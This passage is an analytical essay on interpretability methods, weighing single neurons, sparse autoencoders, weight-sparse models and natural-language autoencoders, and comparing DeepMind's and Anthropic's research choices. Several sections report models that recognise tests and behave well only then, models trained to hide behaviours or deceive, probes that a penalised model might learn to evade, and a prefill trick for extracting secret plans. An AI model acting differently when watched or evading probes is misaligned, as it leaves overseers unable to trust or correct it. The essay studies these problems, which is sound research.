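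They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that is true in general, researchers could use one vocabulary for the whole model instead of training a separate SAE for each layer, as they usually do.

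The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons on the practical tasks at which SAEs had done badly. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

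Neurons also tend to perform worse than a trained classifier, so they haven't solved the problem that made DeepMind's team change course. Their advantage is that they are already part of the model and need no extra training. A laboratory that wants a detector that doesn't need labelled data now has to decide whether an SAE improves on neurons enough to be worth training, and it can't learn that from comparisons with linear probes.

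The post also contains a better example of a new finding. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. People had already suspected this about such methods, so the neuron researchers aren't the only ones who would have predicted it, but the finding still gives developers useful information about a safety measure.

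### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's 8% came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In each of the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The contrast was greatest in Google's Gemma 3 family:

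| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | about 37,000 | about 1,330,000 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |
| Average number per layer | about 780 | about 4,600 |

In the other three families, the number rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

Even Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert has 512 neurons and runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With it included, they kept 832 of 4,608 neurons, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all 4,608 neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is still a small share, but it is 1.5 times the 8% that people had been quoting.

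These results make a complete account much harder to use, since someone reading one description per second would need about 79 hours to get through the neurons for one token. They don't show that neurons are unreadable, because a model could use 286,000 perfectly clear neurons on every token. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs described a layer with fewer than 300 active latents, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the SAEs' reconstructions captured only about two thirds of the variance. A fair comparison would count how many latents and how many neurons it takes to describe the same model with the same rise in loss.

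inneratom-ai's result is also consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only enough of the model to choose between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai needed enough to predict ordinary text nearly as well as before. Neurons may work well for studying one narrow behaviour but poorly for checking that a model contains no deception.

### Readable parts and complex behaviour

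Several researchers thought that the neuron results, even if correct, explained little about how models do anything complicated. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports some of the reactions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata himself accepted that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

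Combinations matter because a model can behave in ways that can't be predicted from any single part. Suppose one neuron stands for "the user is a beginner", another for "this code has a flaw" and a third for "give a short answer". Each is harmless on its own. But if the model mentions flaws to experts and leaves them out for beginners, the deception comes from how the neurons interact, and an auditor could describe every neuron correctly and still miss it. A complete list of SAE latents would have the same limitation, so this problem counts against using neurons for ambitious reverse-engineering but isn't a reason to prefer SAEs.

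testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked for tests on stranger text, including gibberish, attempts to get past a model's refusals, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation of what a model will do should be more informative than just reading the prompt. This is close to what Lakatos meant by a new prediction. Describing a neuron that fires on text about Colorado adds little if the text already mentions Colorado. It would add a lot if it let someone predict a mistake that the text gives no reason to expect.

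### What would be left of superposition

Cammarata presents his results as evidence against superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which is when a neuron fires on several things. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one of the possible explanations for it. A model could have exactly as many concepts as neurons and still spread each concept over several neurons.

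Readable neurons would count against the idea that a model stores its concepts by overlapping them across neurons, but they would strengthen the case that concepts overlap in the residual stream. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 dimensions, and 458,752 neurons each add a direction to it, which is 112 directions per dimension. Unless the great majority of these neurons duplicate one another, the model must be fitting far more concepts into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks that did something similar, which fitted five concepts into two dimensions.

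The neuron results leave much of the programme's core in place. They fit the view in SAE research that concepts correspond to directions, but suggest looking for the list of directions in the model's own neurons. They cast some doubt on the other part of the core, that only a few concepts are active at a time, because a few hundred is very different from a few hundred thousand. They mainly threaten dictionary learning, because there is much less reason to learn a list from data if the model already has a good one.

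To supersede SAEs by Lakatos's standard, neuron researchers would also have to explain why SAEs worked as well as they did. Perhaps an SAE's latents are readable because they approximate single neurons, or small groups of neurons that tend to fire together. Researchers could check this by comparing each latent's direction with the directions of the neurons that feed into that layer. If most latents each matched one neuron or a small group, the rival theory would account for the SAE's successes. But if many readable latents matched no such group, SAEs would be finding something that researchers would miss by listing neurons.

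### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by changing the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to zero. A weight sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so zeroing most of them left each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

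They could then trace some behaviours from start to finish. In Python, for instance, text that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one. One neuron in the model detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double. A later layer found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text, where the model used it to choose the closing mark. Across several simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

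This approach shows researchers the connections as well as the concepts, whereas SAEs mostly show only the concepts. But such a model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the researchers couldn't keep the models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Nobody could build a competitive commercial model this way, though Leo Gao, who led the work, defends ambitious reverse-engineering on other grounds.

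Weight-sparse models don't recover what SAEs found either, since the SAEs' successes were in models people already use. The researchers began to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model would produce a matching change in the ordinary one. This method would be a real competitor to dictionary learning if it worked on a large model, but the early results were on very small ones.

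The method shows that a network can be forced to work without much overlap between concepts, but this isn't evidence against superposition. The large amount of compute it requires is what one would expect if overlapping concepts were an efficient way for ordinary networks to use their space. Some of that compute is needed because current chips are inefficient at multiplying by matrices that are mostly zeros.

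### Explanations in words

A method that Anthropic published in May 2026 competes with SAEs on their most promising use, finding things that nobody has named in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Like an SAE, the two models learn by reducing the reconstruction error and need no labels. But their output is a readable paragraph, whereas an SAE produces a list of latents that someone has to interpret.

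Anthropic's researchers used the method to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings with other methods. On a benchmark that asks an AI agent to work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions beat the baselines, sometimes without seeing any of the training data. SAEs had mostly done badly at this kind of work, so there is now a decent argument that a better method for auditing exists.

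The method is a better tool but not yet a better theory. It doesn't explain whether concepts are directions or how a model combines them, and no number of paragraphs adds up to a complete list of concepts. Training also doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so a misleading paragraph scores well if the second model can rebuild the activations from it.

### Superseded for a few weeks

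The argument over neurons changed quickly enough to mislead anyone who acted on it immediately. Cammarata's essay appeared in October 2026, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI was in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The paper with the 8% figure followed on November 10. A laboratory head who read it that week could reasonably have thought that neurons had made SAEs obsolete. Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai had shown that the figure depended on which neurons were counted and that larger models needed more neurons.

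The correction may itself be revised, since inneratom-ai has promised a further study to test Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job, and has invited Goodfire to point out mistakes in the first study. As of early December 2026, neurons had matched SAEs on a few tasks and cost less, but nobody had used them to explain the SAEs' successes in general. These results are a good reason to include neurons as a baseline in every new SAE experiment and to stop using SAEs for any job that neurons do equally well, but they don't establish that neurons have superseded SAEs in Lakatos's sense.

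The history of research on single neurons is a warning against concluding too early that an approach has failed. In 2023 most of the field thought that reading single neurons had failed, and it had good evidence, including the median score of 0 out of 14. A few researchers continued, and within three years better tools and newer models had made the approach the most serious rival to the method that had replaced it.

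## Weighing more investment against moving people elsewhere

The comeback of single neurons is an argument for patience, but a laboratory head also has to consider what the researchers who persisted would have achieved on other work. Interpretability researchers publicly debated this in 2025 and 2026, focusing mostly on ambitious reverse-engineering in general, with SAEs as the main example.

### What better scores taught DeepMind's team

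Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs, at first trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said of the first half of that year, "I honestly don't think I learned that much." The team could tell from its scores which of two SAEs reconstructed activations better, but not what either was good for. If a new design had cut the unexplained share of the variance from 25% to 20%, nobody could have said how much closer the team was to a useful tool, because nobody knew whether an auditor needs 20%, 5% or 0.1%.

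In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that they had learned far more from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. Their main example came from Anthropic, whose researchers measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The measured rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, though DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would help with this kind of abstract concept.

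The team concluded that the next researcher assigned would probably do more good on tasks like this than on reverse-engineering. They wanted their work to be useful within about ten years. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, might arrive in two to five years, and they gave extra weight to work that would help by then.

A defender of SAEs can accept all of this about reconstruction scores and reply that the team should have kept studying SAEs but changed its tests. Google DeepMind's researchers partly agree. They were still excited about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming, though they noted that plenty of people were already doing this. The Sonnet example is also one where the researchers knew which concept they were looking for, and SAEs usually do worse than other methods in such cases. It doesn't show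 who would have noticed the problem if the model had never mentioned being tested. But the argument for moving people requires only that the next person would achieve more elsewhere, which could be true even if SAEs are good at discovery.

### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

In a comment under Google DeepMind's statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He said he had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems because of his doubts about it.

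Hendrycks and Hiscott had set out the reasons in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They thought researchers shouldn't expect to explain a large model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also has to leave out rare cases, where many safety failures occur.

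They added a list of older methods that had caused excitement and then faded. One was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a classifier. In 2020 researchers found that the maps hardly changed when they set some of the classifier's layers to random values. Korznikov and colleagues later found something similar with SAEs, which did nearly as well on standard tests when held close to random directions.

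Hendrycks deserves some credit for publishing his doubts early. He and Hiscott also recommend looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, which is close to the simple method that worked on Sonnet 4.5. But the argument from terabytes is about explaining a whole model. Someone could have believed it in 2023 and still expected an SAE to detect harmful requests well, so it didn't predict the result that changed DeepMind's mind. A general forecast of failure is also easy to get right, because most research ideas fail, and a sceptic who dismisses every unfashionable field may dismiss one that later succeeds, as neural networks did.

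Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, makes roughly this point in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and that language generation and reinforcement learning were also out of fashion before they became central to AI. His list includes only fields that recovered, so it can't show how often dismissed fields do. He argues more convincingly against the comparison with weather, saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and so should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

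Potts also concedes that he can't name a case where interpretability has clearly made AI safer. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability to prepare for when such tests stop working. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources to go to reverse-engineering, but they don't want all of it to stop. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests.

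### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), comparing it to debugging software. A programmer who doesn't know why a program fails can make it print a few values and guess from those. A debugger can pause the program and show its whole state, which often lets the programmer discover several false assumptions at once. Understanding a model might help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one that suspects it is being tested may give identical answers, and asking more questions may not distinguish them.

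Gao's other reason is that future models will probably differ a lot from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next kind of model.

Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks good feedback. One possible test is to write an explanation of when each part of a model is active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanations predict, and check whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker tests. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that there is a lot of room for progress. But a team can't measure its improvement with a test on which everything scores zero, and a weaker test may be as uninformative as the reconstruction scores were.

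His example of progress is more persuasive. In 2022 researchers traced a simple behaviour in a small language model to more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. With 64 channels per head, that is over 1,500 channels. In the weight-sparse models that Gao's team trained, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. Gao admits the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

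A commenter under Gao's post argued that the goal is unattainable because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. A researcher who settles for a well-supported but uncertain answer seems no different from a pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue because it was likely to produce new tools.

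Another commenter's reason to continue may be better. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then try to reduce it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way the probe misses. A developer who understood where the deception came from might be able to remove the cause instead.

These are decent arguments for ambitious interpretability, but weaker ones for SAEs. Gao is most hopeful about weight-sparse models, and he lists a variant of the SAE as only one of several other approaches. A laboratory head could agree with his whole post and still move people from SAEs to another approach on his list.

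### Newton, Darwin and the ten-year limit

In a comment under Google DeepMind's statement, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected to how the team chose its projects. He argued that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from important science. He gave the example of Newton, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it, and who would have done worse if he had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

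DeepMind's team had partly conceded this in an appendix. They thought undirected exploration might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wanted some of the field to do it. But they expected too many people to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" work. Ngo then said he regretted the word because it combined two complaints. He thought some safety researchers had stopped trying to make models safer and were mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company heads, while others were still trying, but as engineers rather than scientists. He put pragmatic interpretability in the engineering group and worried that it would drift towards persuasion. For example, a team that learns to stop models from recognising tests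 might mostly supply evidence for policy debates.

Ngo wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people could know in advance would be safe if it succeeded. He thought engineering without such understanding relied on luck and could do harm. Shah answered that almost anything can do harm, and that he expected the engineering to reduce risk substantially overall. Neither persuaded the other, and by then they were arguing mostly about how much partial fixes reduce the danger from AI rather than about the history of breakthroughs. A laboratory head who agrees with Shah about partial fixes has a reason to favour proxy tasks even if Ngo is right about Newton.

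Ngo's objection also fits SAEs less well than it seems to. SAE researchers had a theory of impact from the beginning, which was that a complete list of concepts would let them rule out deception. The work from which Nanda learned so little in early 2024 was an attempt to improve a score rather than open-ended exploration.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, defended curiosity with a story about Venetian glass. According to *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), craftsmen near Venice had learned to make fine lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used such lenses to improve the newly invented telescope and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

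A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about whether the earth goes round the sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. As revised, the story supports giving people time to explore when they have a serious question and an instrument that already works. Galileo saw Jupiter's moons within about seven months of hearing of the telescope. His example doesn't show how long to keep improving an instrument that does badly at spotting ships.

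### What proxy tasks reward

A different complaint is that proxy tasks reward improving a metric more than explaining a model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for changing a chosen metric. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it have to compete with simple methods that skip that work. If projects are continued only on the basis of the metric, those that beat the simple methods will survive, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

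For detection, it is reasonable to worry that scores miss what researchers learn from a method. DeepMind's linear probe identified harmful requests almost perfectly, but the team learned very little from it about how the model represents harm. If an SAE had scored 0.95 but had also shown why the model confuses questions about chemistry homework with ones about poisons, a team that looked only at the score would have dropped it.

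DeepMind's team allows for this, because a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation. In one project that Nanda's team supervised, researchers used SAEs to study why models hallucinate. They found latents that seemed to respond to whether the model had information about a person or thing. If they did, changing these latents should change whether the model answers "I don't know". By changing them, the researchers could make the model invent answers where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. The test measured behaviour, but the researchers could have thought of it only after forming an idea of what was happening inside the model.

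The method that does best on a proxy task can still be the wrong one to choose. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it is about to lie. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and miss any serious deception. A commenter under the team's statement described a subtler case. Researchers can get secrets out of today's models by forcing an answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is", which may work partly because the models don't guard against it. If a more capable model did, a method that reads activations could outperform this trick, even though the trick beats it on today's models. SAEs might therefore rank higher on future models than on today's, though nobody has produced evidence that they would.

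Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two on it without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then used it for tasks such as making the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's researchers accept that the project might have failed if it had started from a proxy task. But they add that Lindsey's team has excellent judgement and early access to new models, so a month of open-ended exploration is more likely to produce results for them than for most people.

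### How many people, and which ones

People in this debate often say that "we" should do more or less of something, which can mean at least three things. Someone who calls for less work on SAEs may think that the field has too many people on them, that the next person should work on something else, or that nobody should work on them. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

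Suppose a field has 125 researchers, with a on SAEs and b on proxy tasks, and the value of their work is:

V = 12√a + 10√b

Output grows with the square root of the number of people, so four times as many people produce only twice as much. With the invented figures of 12 for SAEs and 10 for proxy tasks, the same number of people would produce more working on SAEs.

| On SAEs | On proxy tasks | Total value | Next person adds, on SAEs | Next person adds, on proxy tasks |
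|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 170.0 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 74 | 51 | 174.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 75 | 171.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 125 | 111.8 | 12.00 | 0.45 |

In this example, SAEs are the most valuable subject in the field, but if 100 people start out working on them, that is about 26 too many. A newcomer should choose proxy tasks, but 74 of the 100 should stay. Moving those 26 raises the total by less than 3%, while moving everyone lowers it by about a third.

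Advice about where one more researcher should work also goes out of date as people follow it. If 50 researchers leave SAEs because they read that the marginal researcher should, the next researcher should join SAE work instead. DeepMind's advice was about conditions in December 2025, so someone deciding a year later would have to check how many people had followed it.

Google DeepMind's researchers thought that SAEs hadn't been useful enough to justify the field's investment and that the next person should do pragmatic work, but that ambitious reverse-engineering needn't stop. They were less sure that it was overcrowded, which they found hard to judge. Counting people by camp is difficult because many belong to more than one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists Nanda under pragmatic interpretability, but also Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open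 problems in reverse-engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more mechanistic work that April.

To place one person, a laboratory head can compare what that person would do in each team over the next few months, without a headcount of the whole field. The best placement may differ between a new hire and someone who has trained SAEs for two years, because the experienced researcher would lose time by switching. A laboratory could therefore stop hiring for SAEs without moving anyone off them.

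Almost no one in these exchanges thought everyone should leave. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted a smaller effort, and Gao's sharpest critic wanted some ambitious work to continue. But like Musgrave, they didn't say how large the remaining share should be.

### Deadlines and cheaper experiments

The most urgent argument for moving people is that a slow project is worth little if AI becomes dangerous before it finishes. DeepMind's team doesn't rely entirely on this argument. They also think quick feedback would make research more efficient even if AGI were twenty years away. One of Gao's supporters answered that a research direction counts as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". If AI agents can run most of the experiments, that work might take less than ten years.

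By late 2026 there was good evidence that agents could do a lot of this work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models by the length of the tasks they could complete, based on how long the tasks took human testers. Their organisation, the evaluator METR, had found earlier that this length doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Some abilities were still improving exponentially in METR's update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

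Much SAE research consists of checkable tasks. An agent can train an SAE with a new sparsity penalty, run the standard tests and report whether the scores went up. But when Kinniment and her colleagues gave models a task that depends on judgement, designing new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. SAE developers have lacked a convincing measure of success since 2023, so although agents can now produce more SAEs than ever, people still have to work out how to tell whether one is any good.

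The work that agents can't do also limits how much they speed up the whole. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding may speed up research much less than one would expect, because other work becomes the bottleneck, though Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree. If a share p of a project becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of:

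s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If half of the work becomes five times faster, s is about 1.67. Even if that half took no time, s would be only 2.

AI agents speed up the development of AI as well, which brings the deadline closer. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The figure for the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when the researchers included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).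 Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put AI systems that fully take over their own improvement less than a year away.

Whether a slow project finishes in time therefore depends on which kind of research speeds up more. If the project would take T years at the old pace and the deadline was D years away at the old pace, it finishes in time when:

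T/s < D/c

Here c is the factor by which AI development has sped up. At the old pace, a six-year project with a deadline seven years away would finish a year early. If agents make half of the work five times faster, the project takes 3.6 years. But if c is 2, the deadline is now 3.5 years away, and the project finishes about five weeks late despite the faster work.

Nobody has measured s for interpretability. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that most research on AI capabilities will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new ideas. The author spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain, but the reasoning fits METR's results. It also supports an argument for pragmatic research that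 DeepMind's team didn't emphasise in 2025. Agents are most useful when a task has a clear score, and proxy tasks provide one, so AI labour may help pragmatic research more than it helps the slow programmes whose supporters hope it will rescue them.

Faster experiments strengthen the case for counting how many attempts a programme has made as well as how many months it has run. If agents can try twenty sparsity penalties in a month and none of them fixes a fault, the laboratory has learned about as much as a team in 2024 would have in a year or more. But if the fault needs a new idea, more attempts of this kind won't bring a fix sooner.

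Agents also reduce the number of people needed to keep a small effort going. A team that once needed three people to train SAEs, interpret the latents and run comparisons might now need one person and several agents, although the computing power would cost as much as before. That person could rerun the old tests on each new model and try any promising idea from outside the laboratory. If most experiments no longer need a researcher's time, keeping someone on SAEs takes less away from proxy tasks than it did in March 2025.

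## Why Anthropic continued while DeepMind cut back

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had access to the same published results in March 2025 but made different decisions about SAEs, though the difference was smaller than it sounds. DeepMind kept using SAEs and later released a new set, while Anthropic kept training them but relied more and more on other methods.

### What DeepMind stopped and what it kept

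Smith and colleagues wrote that their team was, "for the moment", giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research, meaning work to understand and improve SAEs rather than use them. The team would keep SAEs as a tool and was particularly interested in using them to investigate strange failures in models. It added that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". But it was also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, so it wasn't just switching to another kind of dictionary learning.

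The team said it might return to SAE research if it saw a direction that looked both important and tractable, or significant progress on the main faults of SAEs. It gave no figure or date for either, so an outsider would have struggled to show that either condition had been met. Meanwhile, it planned to compare models to find out what training had changed. It also planned to study models that researchers had trained to deceive and models that reason in writing before they answer. Google DeepMind also formed a subteam to make its products safer with methods that use a model's internals.

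In July 2025 Neel Nanda discussed the change with Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin summed up Nanda's view of interpretability as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda still thought SAEs had practical uses, because even if one is expensive to train, a laboratory only has to train it once and can then use it cheaply many times.

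On 22 December 2025, three weeks after its statement on pragmatic interpretability, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. The release suggests that DeepMind still thought SAEs had some use. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as a way to enable research outside the company, which fits the March decision. DeepMind had stopped treating better SAEs as a goal of its own, but it made a large one-off effort so that other people could continue. Musgrave's advice to keep a small effort going somewhere in the community is easier to follow when a large laboratory releases tools like these.

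Shah and Farquhar confirm that by July 2026 the team had moved most of its effort to other subjects. It had helped add linear probes to Gemini, Google's main family of models, to detect misuse. It investigated suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model had intended harm. Engels and others on the team built simple AI agents that find differences in how two models behave. They reported that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seemed to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

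The probes are the best evidence that DeepMind's decision to cut back on SAEs had good results. They were the baseline in the team's experiment and now help protect a product that very many people use. Smith and colleagues had expected this, writing in March 2025 that linear probes could already be used in several ways for monitoring that takes little compute. But the probes don't show that the cutback was necessary. A laboratory could have learned from the same experiment that probes work and still kept a few people on SAEs, and nobody knows what they would have found.

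### What Anthropic went on doing

In March, the same month as DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing. Its researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE whose latents can affect several later layers, and used them to draw attribution graphs, which show which latents influenced which others as the model produced a particular answer. The work must have begun long before March, so it wasn't a reply to DeepMind. A *LessWrong* user commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* found few new ideas in the work and called it mostly a triumph of engineering, "massive compute and painstaking manual analysis".

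In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on why interpretability was urgent. He set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He argued that seeing inside models might help people block attempts to get round the models' safeguards and find out what dangerous knowledge the models have. He also gave commercial reasons. For example, lenders can't use an opaque model to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. His goal doesn't depend on any particular method, so Anthropic could meet it without SAEs.

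Anthropic's researchers also kept making SAEs better by the usual measures. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, describes a new way to choose an SAE's starting directions. Instead of starting every latent in a random direction, the researchers picked one real activation x for each latent, subtracted the average μ of those they had picked, and mixed in some random noise r:

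w = 0.8(x − μ) + 0.2r

Training then started from directions that the model was already using. In the largest SAE, with 524,000 latents, about 17% fewer latents were active on each token, and the reconstruction error fell by about 4%. DeepMind's team had stopped working on such improvements because it couldn't tell how useful they were. Having fewer active latents is of some practical use, since an auditor has less to read, but the notes don't show that the new SAEs found anything the old ones had missed.

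The same notes contain a discovery that no task had required. One latent fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages and on the eyes of faces drawn with keyboard characters or in web graphics code. When the researchers turned down a latent for "smile", Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model drew a frown instead.

Anthropic also used SAEs on new models before release, including *Claude Mythos Preview*. The model's system card describes its abilities and safety tests. According to *Section 4b* of an online digest of the card, an automated system used latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without properly doing the task). It regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged some of them. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the digest, describes an SAE that Anthropic trained on a version of the model, with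 latents for "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". So the company was still training new SAEs about a year after DeepMind cut back.

Latents can help monitor transcripts even though SAEs had lost to linear probes at what sounds like the same job. Unlike a filter that must stop every harmful request, a latent that picks out transcripts for someone to read can miss many cases and still be useful.

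### Latents that look alike

Anthropic's researchers were also finding new faults in the method. Their *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May begins with a model asked the colour of grass. Two latents fire on the word "green", promote green-related words and appear at similar depths in the model. Only the first affected the answer, although someone who looked only at these similarities would expect both to matter. When the researchers suppressed the first, the model answered "red". Suppressing the second changed nothing, because it represented the codes that web designers use for green. When they asked for the code instead, suppressing the second latent changed the code for green to the code for blue.

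The researchers proposed looking at which later latents each one influences. They collected ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which would change the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group. They scored the rank of the right latent like this:

score = (rank − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

A score of 0 means the model ranked the right latent first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Given only the text that activates each latent, Opus 4.7 scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the later latents improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each latent promotes improved it to 0.355.

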